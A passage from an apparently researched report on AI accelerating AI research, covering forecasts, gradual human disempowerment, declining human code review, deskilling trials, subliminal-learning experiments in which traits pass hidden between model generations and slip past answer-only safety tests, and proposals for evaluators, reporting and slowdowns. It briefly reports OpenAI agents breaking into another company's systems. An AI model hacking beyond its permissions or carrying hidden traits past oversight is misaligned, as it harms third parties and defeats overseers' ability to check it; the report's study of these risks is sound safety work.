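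Before METR published its assessment, Lifland's median forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher was around 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR is right, AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast in November. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

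They then made several new estimates. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste" (its skill at choosing what to investigate) in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending the productivity gains that employees report gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI does gives late 2027. They also reran their older model and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. These runs had a median of February 2027, but the date was later when they also had to match a smaller speed-up in May. The group has not worked out why its model was wrong in August, and calls its analysis of the error highly preliminary.

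Other forecasters revised their views too. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates that a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, who in 2018 expected a slow takeoff, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks the revisions go in the right direction but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility.

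The size of these revisions depends heavily on METR's central estimate. If the true speed-up were 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of it, AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of a little over 1.2, within the range Ryan Greenblatt had predicted.

### How much agreement is worth

Forecasts like these are good evidence of what informed people believe and how much they disagree. They can also show which evidence would change people's minds, as METR's pilot did. But they can't establish whether AI will sustain its own acceleration, because the forecasters don't know how much harder the next improvements will be. According to CSET's workshop report, some observers see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software.

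Agreement among forecasters is often partly due to shared data. Clark, Cotra and the AI Futures Project have all relied on METR's time horizons, and several of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed cited them too. After November, many of the same people relied on METR's assessment of one company. If ten forecasters extend the same trend line and get 2027, their agreement is weaker evidence than ten independent forecasts would be, because an error in the data would mislead all of them.

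Selection also affects the results. People who think recursive self-improvement is important are more likely to write about it, forecast it for a living or agree to be interviewed about it. The sceptical academics may have the opposite bias, since belief in an intelligence explosion can hurt a person's reputation in their field. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel draws on a wider group, but many of its members probably follow AI research less closely.

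Clark's company also benefits if investors believe that AI will soon do its own research. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, though companies have a legal reason to be careful with claims in a prospectus. The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause, and short timelines make a pause seem more urgent. These interests don't make the forecasts wrong, and Clark says he reached his view reluctantly from public evidence.

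### Forecasts that were too slow or too fast

Several recent forecasts have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In early 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured on software tasks, at 50% reliability, was about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By March she thought this was too low, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Clark reports that she came to see about 100 hours as a reasonable expectation. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from the same period, predicted that AI would make research inside AI companies about twice as fast in early 2028. METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic came close to this more than a year before that date.

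The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. In April 2025, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gave Lifland's median for a superhuman programmer as 2027 by one method and 2028 by another. In May, a revision to the first method moved its median to 2029. In December, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the group's median for full coding automation three to five years later than in April, mostly because of changes to the model rather than new evidence about AI.

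AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is his estimate of when a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The project moved its dates slightly earlier again in August, before the much larger change in November.

Small changes to a forecasting model's assumptions can considerably move the date it gives, even when nothing about AI itself has changed. In the spring version of its model, the AI Futures Project got a date of June 2028 by assuming that time horizons double every four months. Assuming four and a half months moved the date to October 2028. Requiring AI to handle much longer tasks before it could replace programmers moved it again, to December 2029.

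The ranges are often more informative than the medians, which on their own can make a forecaster seem much more certain than he is. Lifland's 80% range for his first 2027 forecast was 2025 to 2039, and the range for 2028 was 2025 to beyond 2050.

Other forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. I. J. Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978. More recently, Ramez Naam found that forecasts of the length of tasks AI could complete exceeded OpenAI's own records. That gap widened in the same months in which METR found Anthropic moving faster than almost anyone had expected.

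## How people could come to serve the process they started

Most of these forecasts are about how fast AI will improve, not what people will be doing in the meantime. METR found that researchers at Anthropic were still in control in late 2026, with AI mostly assisting them. The worry is that AI could end up in control, with people assisting it, without anyone deciding that this should happen.

People could end up taking direction from AI and doing only the tasks it can't yet do. For example, an AI might plan a year of experiments and send the staff a list of chips to replace, contracts to sign and answers to grade. The list would get shorter with each new model.

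People could also keep the power to approve AI's work but lose the ability to check it. The company's procedures would look the same as before, with a person's name on every decision.

People and institutions could also be steered into supplying the next generation of AI with money, data and permission. This could happen even if no AI wants anything. A company that depends on selling its next model and a government that depends on the company's taxes both have reasons to keep the process going, even if many of the people involved would rather slow it down.

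### Butler and Wiener

In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, described something like this in *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper that applied Darwin's theory of evolution to machinery. He argued that machines were developing much faster than animals or plants, and that people were breeding them by building whichever ones worked best. He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

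In Butler's account, people had their own reasons for wanting better machines, and more and more of them spent their working lives looking after them. This could happen without the machines having any wishes of their own. Butler proposed destroying every machine. If people replied that this was impossible, he wrote, that proved their servitude had already begun.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, was more concerned with speed. In a 1960 article for *Science*, he argued that people can understand a machine in principle and still lose control of it, because it finishes acting before they work out what it is doing. He also thought that people want a servant who is both intelligent and completely obedient, and that they can't have both. His example was a Greek slave who ended up running the life of his less intelligent Roman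 master. I. J. Good's later proviso, that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it, relies on the intelligent servant to solve this problem.

### Why institutions serve people now

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if AI improves slowly and no AI tries to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states now serve human interests fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but the systems also need people to run them. The researchers think this need matters more than it seems, because nobody has ever seen what happens without it. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Companies make what people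 want largely because people have wages to spend.

If AI does the work more cheaply than people, wages fall, and people matter less as customers. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that hand over more decisions to AI. Companies and students also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes the switch to AI more likely.

Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages will eventually have less to spend if it lets its schools decay. If most of its revenue comes from a few AI companies instead, the schools hardly affect the budget, but the electricity supply to data centres affects it a great deal. Voters can still complain about the schools, but the government has one less reason to respond.

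Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas need people to spread them, so an idea that ruined the communities that believed it tended to disappear along with them. AI systems that write and read much of the text that circulates would weaken this safeguard.

These changes reinforce one another. AI companies can use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and favourable laws then make them wealthier. If a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue that reward more effectively than people did.

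In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment", people stay rich, perhaps through shares or state payments, but have less and less say in what the economy is for. In the severe one, they can't afford land or energy because AI can put both to more profitable use. The loss could be permanent, because people would have little left that the institutions need.

I find this more convincing about the direction of the pressure than about its strength. Retired people in rich countries do little paid work, yet governments look after them rather well, because they vote and own property. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that governments still depend on these people's working relatives, and on workers who expect to retire themselves. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted AI progress.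 If progress stalls while AI can do only some jobs, people keep much of their bargaining power.

Kulveit and colleagues mention that a similar argument could also apply to research. Researchers at an AI company have influence partly because the company can't build a model without them. They can refuse to work on a project, insist on another test or resign. Once AI agents do most of the work, a resignation disrupts the company much less.

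Inside an AI company, the argument goes, each task delegated to AI is useful, so the company delegates more. AI then produces more work than the staff can review, people get worse at work they no longer do, and the models that do the work shape their own successors. Researchers have tested each of these steps, though mostly outside AI companies.

### Each delegation pays

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product.

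*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3.

AI probably didn't cause all of this. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and got a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times by April 2026. This is still less reliable than a randomised trial, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two other methods put the average effect of starting to use AI at only 14% to 18%, and neither result was statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues think these methods underestimate a gain that grows with practice.

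The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers hadn't just split their work into smaller pieces. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, but nobody measured what the extra code was worth. The company clearly gained by its chosen measure, and probably in other ways that are harder to see.

An improvement on the chosen measure may be enough for people to keep delegating more to AI. Some companies give their staff little choice. He and colleagues mention that Shopify made effective use of AI a "fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. Companies that build AI have another reason to delegate, because faster research gets them to their next product sooner.

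### Output outgrows review

By the end of the same study, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. Pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. On these figures, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

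Human review also became less thorough. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved without comment roughly twice as many as before.

This did no obvious harm. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to fix a bug after an AI-written change than to add a feature. This is decent evidence that automated review can replace much of the human review in ordinary software, at least for a while. But both measures miss problems that nobody has noticed, and He and colleagues warn that they also miss code that will be hard to maintain.

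Mistakes are harder to catch and fix in AI research than in customer-facing software, where users will complain about a broken button. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that a flaw in research code can end up inside a trained model. The company may never detect the flaw, and correcting it means training the model again.

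Bodkin and colleagues also found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line, and far fewer on code from accounts that run fleets of agents. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a broader study of open-source software, found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Better code could partly explain the drop in comments, but it wouldn't explain why these contributors got less scrutiny than core members.

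Staff at frontier companies describe much the same thing. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will" to take real responsibility for work that the models drive, and that he barely looks at raw code. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first produced. He thought people had still been reading the code about one model generation earlier.

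Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described stages of AI adoption and placed Anthropic at the third, in which people step in only when something goes wrong. He said the company was pushing towards a fourth, in which Claude starts most of the agents. These are remarks by individuals, and Bodkin and colleagues chose them to support a proposal, but the speakers have little reason to understate how much they read.

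All of this could happen even if an expert could understand everything the AI writes. The AI only has to write more than people can keep up with, as Wiener's argument about speed would suggest. People can then approve work without understanding it. At Anthropic, a person has to supervise, correct and approve the work that Claude "leads", but doesn't have to be able to explain it.

### Do people lose the skills they need?

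Even with plenty of time, a reviewer needs to be able to tell good work from bad. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how AI help affects people learning something new. According to InfoQ (2026), the participants were 52 mostly junior engineers who had to learn Trio, a programming library new to all of them. They did two coding tasks, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz.

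The group with AI scored 17% lower and did not finish significantly faster. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports an effect of 0.74 standard deviations (*p* = 0.010), meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in a hundred trials.

People who asked the AI conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the gap in scores may partly reflect differences between the people in each group. Another possible reason for the result, according to The Decoder, is that the group without AI ran into many more errors and apparently learned from them.

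In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand code that an agent has just written for them, which is closer to oversight. They had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves.

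The agent group finished faster and with more accurate code, but did much worse on questions about what their own code contained and how it worked. Everyone then had to extend their program without an agent. The agent group did only slightly better at this despite starting from better code, and did worse when the researchers controlled for that advantage, but the students still preferred the agents.

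Both trials tested how well people understood something new to them. The evidence on whether experts lose skills they already have comes mainly from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before four clinics introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after, 1,443 in total. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

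That is a large drop for experienced doctors in so short a time. But the study was not randomised, and seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

A more recent Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

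| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. The experienced doctors had got no measurable help from it, so they may not have relied on it much. The confidence interval for their group is also wide enough to include a fall to about 23%, which would not be much smaller than the Polish one.

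Whether people learn or lose skills also depends on how they use the tool. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about a thousand high-school students who practised mathematics. Access to a plain GPT-4 tutor raised their practice scores by 48% but lowered their later exam scores by 17%. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while AI evaluated and guided them, and improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures.

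None of these studies followed AI researchers. Looking for polyps is a visual skill that a doctor uses all day, while a researcher may choose an important new direction only a few times a year. Some skills also stop mattering. Few programmers can read the machine code their compilers produce, which does little harm because compilers are predictable and very well tested. AI agents are less predictable and less well tested, so people still need to be able to catch their mistakes.

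The larger problem may be people who never acquire the skill. Junior researchers learn judgement partly by running experiments that fail. If agents run all the experiments, a company could eventually have nobody to replace its senior staff. But that would take years, so it matters more if AI progress is gradual than if a takeoff happens within months.

### A model's choices shape its successor

A model affects what the next model becomes when it writes training data, practice tasks or scoring rules, or when it decides which experimental results to show people. Reviewers could see much of this influence if they looked. The experiments on *subliminal learning* concern influence that reviewers could not see by reading the data.

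*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who told a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

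According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the likely explanation is that a preference shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that learns to imitate those numbers picks up the same shift. This works mainly when teacher and student started as the same model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that the effect did not appear when the starting models were different.

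Recursive self-improvement involves more than one step, so Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, repeated the process for ten generations. They trained a teacher model on 90 examples that favoured owls and had it continue up to 30,000 number lists. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the answers that contained only numbers. Each copy produced the numbers used to train the next, so only the first teacher was trained on text about owls.

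When asked to choose an animal, the teachers always mentioned owls. The first generation of students did so 55.6% of the time and the tenth 21.1%, while the original model never did in 300 answers. After the first generation, the rate fell by about a tenth with each new one.

The models could also have the preference without showing it. When Vo and colleagues removed the instructions that the model normally receives before a conversation, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls. Measurements of its internal activity still showed a shift towards the teachers that preferred owls on every question. A safety test that checked only the model's answers, under conditions slightly different from those in training, would have missed the preference.

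But the effect is fragile. Vo and colleagues chose two of their three lineages because the teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, and the trait disappeared in another lineage whose teacher mostly replied in words. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they adjusted all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, which saves computation by training only a small set of added weights. In one of their LoRA tests, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when it had none. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the original claims but found that the effect varied between traits, tasks and models.

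An AI company's successive models may share a starting point, since a company can train several versions from one pretrained model. A model from a new pretraining run would not share it. The students in these experiments also trained only on their teacher's output, whereas companies mix in a lot of other data.

A trait that keeps 90% of its strength in each generation loses half of it within seven generations. But if the model also helps choose its successor's training data, and its choices strengthen the trait by 20% each time, the trait grows by 8% per generation (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). Vo and colleagues did not test this second case, which matters most for recursive self-improvement.

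Traits can also spread through public text. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and all of this became training data. Models from other companies can now take on a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. Nobody intended this, and it did little harm, but people supplied the data because they found Sydney interesting.

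### Managers, companies and goals

A natural objection is that people already direct experts who know more than they do. Most hospital directors can't perform heart surgery, and most government ministers can't design a bridge. They rely on qualifications, track records and second opinions, and on the fact that failed operations and collapsed bridges are hard to hide.

AI has some advantages here, because a company can run the same model through thousands of tests, copy it and stop it, none of which a hospital can do with a surgeon. But second opinions work less well. Two independent reviewers who each miss one fault in ten together miss only one in a hundred, but if the second is a copy of the first and misses the same faults, they still miss one in ten. Failures in AI research can also be much harder to see than a collapsed bridge. The comparison with managers is therefore reassuring for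 work with visible results, such as making a program run faster, but much less reassuring for judging whether a new model has the right goals.

Another objection is that the idea of an AI improving itself is confused. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is. He compares a closed loop of AI systems to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, where each pass adds noise instead of information. He argues that agents copied from one model tend to converge on the same tasks, while real improvement needs variety from outside. He cites the agents that answered unpublished NeurIPS questions. The original researchers had rejected their answers, and the agents kept going when an approach was obviously failing.

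If Salvaggio is right, AI companies will need people for longer than the faster forecasts imply. But those people may not have much control, because the work left to them could be supplying the variety and judgement that AI lacks, under AI's direction.

If the "self" in Salvaggio's question is only the model, nothing in 2026 improves itself, since engineers, chip suppliers and investors take part in every generation. If the self is the company, self-improvement is ordinary business, and people who feel they are serving a machine are really serving its owners. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion, and he calls the "intelligence explosion" one of the promises of the AI boom. Investors who believe the promise help pay for the next model.

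This is a good reason not to blame an AI for decisions that executives make. It removes only part of the worry, because an organisation can also escape the control of the people in it. Each executive may want the company to slow down but expect a competitor to take its business if it does. Butler describes something close to this, as do Kulveit and colleagues, and neither account requires the machine to have a self.

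Finally, people still choose the goals. Both Anthropic and OpenAI say so, and METR's assessment gives them some support. That choice gives people real power. In the A-Evolve-Training experiment, for example, people had decided which of the two scores counted, and the agents followed that rule when the scores conflicted.

But people can only choose well if they know what is going on. Suppose agents run 200 experiments and recommend three directions for the next model. A director who picks one has chosen the goal, but only from what the agents decided to show her. Selsam wrote that his colleagues increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world", which suggests that this has started.

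### Delegation or loss of control

People can take instructions from a machine without losing control, as long as somebody can still understand the instructions, change them and stop the process. A driver who follows a satnav chose the destination and can ignore the next turn. A warehouse worker whose scanner directs her from shelf to shelf can't ignore it for long, but her manager can change its instructions.

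Reviewers may approve 99% of an AI's changes because the work is excellent or because they aren't checking it, so the approval rate can't show whether they are still overseeing the AI. A company could learn more by hiding 20 known faults among the changes and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 18, they are delegating the work while still overseeing it, but if they catch only two, their approval means very little, however many signatures the process requires. The company could also ask whether anyone on a team can explain an important change without help from the AI that made it.

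Past decisions can also show whether people still direct the research. They do if they sometimes reject the agents' recommendations, those rejections stand, and the research changes course as a result. If people have only chosen among options the agents prefer, nobody knows whether they could do anything else.

Butler's test, whether people could give their machines up, is still a good test of whether they can stop AI development. OpenAI passed a small version of it when it halted reinforcement learning for two weeks in 2026. A company that could stop for longer only by losing its customers, its investors and its lead would have much weaker control, even if the off switch worked perfectly.

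## What it would take to keep people in charge

OpenAI's two-week halt delayed its work, and every careful review causes some delay too. A company that checks its AI's work thoroughly moves more slowly than a rival that doesn't, so even if nobody wants to give up human control, it probably won't last by default.

As AI speeds up research, skipping human review also gives a company a larger speed advantage. Suppose a new model takes ten weeks of research and four weeks of human review. A company that skips the review finishes in ten weeks instead of fourteen, which makes it 1.4 times as fast. If AI cuts the research to two weeks but the review still takes four, skipping the review makes a company three times as fast.

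In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe, but it removed the promise from its policy in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts this logic and finds it worrying for that reason, since a company could give up its strongest promise without anybody lying or acting in bad faith.

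For oversight to last, it has to get cheaper, or rivals have to gain less by skipping it.

### Research designed for people and AI together

Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, AI researchers at Meta, argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (December 2025) that developers should aim for AI that is good at doing research with people, from the first idea to the last experiment, instead of AI that improves itself alone. They expect this "co-improvement" to be safer, and also faster because fully autonomous self-improvement may take a long time to achieve.

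Developers would have to train and test models for collaboration, as they now do for programming. The director, for example, had to choose from the three directions her agents recommended. A model trained for collaboration might also show her the eight results that count against its top recommendation and ask how she interprets them. She would then have a reason to disagree with the model, and what she learned would help her judge the next set of results.

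The proposal suits late 2026, when Anthropic's gains still come mostly from AI assisting people, but it may not suit the situation a few years later. For some years, a strong chess player with a computer could beat a computer alone, but programs are now so strong that the player adds very little. If AI research goes the same way, human partners will slow the work down, and a company in a hurry will have the same reason to leave them out as it has to skip a review.

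People may also choose agents for themselves. The students who built a game with an agent understood their code less well than those who used a more limited chatbot, but they still preferred agents. Co-improvement could make oversight cheaper while people still improve the research, but it gives a company no reason to keep them once they no longer do.

### What companies would have to report

Governments and the public can't tell how far AI companies have automated their research without data from inside those companies. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), Alan Chan of the AI policy institute GovAI and four co-authors suggested metrics to track, including the share of research spending that goes on capital such as computing, how researchers spend their time, and incidents in which AI subverts the controls on it.

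None of these is enough on its own. If a company spends $3 billion on research staff and $7 billion on computing, capital makes up 70% of the total. A rise to 95% might mean that AI had taken over the researchers' work, or that chips had become more expensive. If researchers had also stopped designing experiments and now spent most of the week approving them, the first explanation would be much more likely.

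In their September paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues put visibility first among three priorities for governments, ahead of steering an explosion and adapting to one. The co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark, so some of the people in charge of this research are asking governments to watch it more closely. Chan and colleagues note that current reporting laws either don't properly cover companies' use of AI in their own research or don't specify which figures to report.

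Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report three kinds of information. Figures on spending and bottlenecks would help researchers estimate whether an intelligence explosion is likely. The share of research contributions made by AI and the pace of algorithmic progress would help them notice if one had begun. The third kind covers how companies decide to use a new model more widely in their own research, which important decisions the model is used for, who oversees it and what has gone wrong.

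The last group is the most informative about human control. One company could report rapid progress and extensive automation while its staff still caught the AI's mistakes and sometimes overruled it, while another could report slower progress even though its staff approved everything. Only information about the decisions would show which company's staff were exercising control.

A practical weakness of reporting is that the measurements are getting worse just as they become more important. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities AI research depends on are becoming harder to measure. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning its models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Anthropic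 still rated the risk as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can check a company's figures and ask for ones it didn't think to collect. For example, when METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this and based its own conclusion partly on evidence that came out later. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no", and that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it, a possibility that looked rather important by November.

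Until recently, evaluators mostly visited companies or worked from documents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would start operating outside human control. In September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for longer, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

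OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the organisations that are to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models (whether the models pursue the goals their developers intend). The working rules provide for a secure place to work on site, conversations with employees and a way to settle disputes. They also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

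An on-site evaluator could find problems that the company has missed. According to rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed it.

But seeing a problem doesn't give an evaluator the power to stop it. Chan and colleagues compare embedded evaluators with the inspectors American regulators place at nuclear plants and the supervisors who oversee banks. A nuclear inspector works for an agency that can order a reactor to shut down. OpenAI invited the evaluators who work there, and they can't order it to do anything.

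Companies also influence what evaluators may publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. METR saw far more for its assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, and the company removed most of the important evidence from that assessment. The terms had improved in that METR had the right to say that Anthropic had removed something. Still, an evaluator with more access sees more that the company needs to keep from its competitors. A government body with legal access could avoid this problem because it could act on secret evidence without publishing it.

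Evaluators are slow, too. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, and Anthropic finished training its newest model in roughly the same period. An evaluator based at the company can start on a new model sooner, but still has to understand that model before the company uses it to build another.

### Agreeing to go slower

If evaluators can't keep up with development, another option is to slow development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes his appeal to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

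The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed. Trump's position is that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press article *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). Nvidia sells the chips that fast development uses, so Huang has a commercial interest in the matter, as do the executives who want their competitors to slow down with them.

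The more serious objection is that a slowdown has drawbacks whoever proposes it. Patients would wait longer for any treatments that better AI helps to find, and a country that slowed down alone might fall behind one that didn't. An agreement that covers only American companies does little to reduce the risk of falling behind.

Supporters of pacing have not solved this problem either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale as a promise to host evaluators, but to slow down only if the whole industry does. He adds that the company's core business plan is to "close the loop", so that AI builds better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Amodei can sincerely want the industry to slow down while his company keeps competing.

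Companies do sometimes stop on their own. In August, after its agents had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI held back training runs that didn't meet its new safety requirements. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said staff would have to wait as long as it took to meet them, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. That is encouraging, but OpenAI was responding to a concrete danger that its own agents had caused, and companies can much more easily put off acting on a general worry about the pace of progress.

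Chan and colleagues list ways governments could make a slower pace binding. One is to limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, for instance to 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about the pace since 2024. A company improving twice as fast would use up its allowance in six months and then have to wait.

A company could get around a limit like this by concentrating on abilities that the index doesn't cover, or by keeping its best model to itself, since Epoch AI can only score models that outsiders can test. Enforcing the limit would therefore require evaluators with access to unreleased models. Companies would also need a way to know that their competitors were complying, and Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare the tools for checking this before negotiating an agreement.

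Their other suggestions include closer oversight of the data centres where AI does research, with a way to pause particular jobs, and running some research agents on networks with no outside connection. They warn that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except one it favours. It could do so legally if the rules let officials decide case by case who has met the safety requirements.

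Countries would also have to avoid frightening each other. A state that thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage might attack or threaten to. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments share reports of incidents and early signs of an intelligence explosion, make clear how they would respond to one, and practise with war games.

Their third priority is adaptation, in case steering fails or comes too late. Governments would prepare emergency plans for mass job losses, conflict or a loss of control, and learn to use AI safely in their own work so that they can decide faster. Powerful AI might also let officials abuse their office with fewer people's cooperation, so Chan and colleagues want AI tools that help the branches of government check one another, and timely access for citizens who want to document and contest abuses. Much of this takes years to set up and would have to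 exist before anybody knew whether it was necessary.

### The thresholds companies have set

Without binding limits, the main rules are the companies' own. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each described a level of AI research ability that is supposed to trigger further precautions. Both the levels and the precautions differ considerably between companies.

Anthropic's threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In its 2025 policy, the company explained this as making two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an updated threshold for automated research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's position at the time was that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

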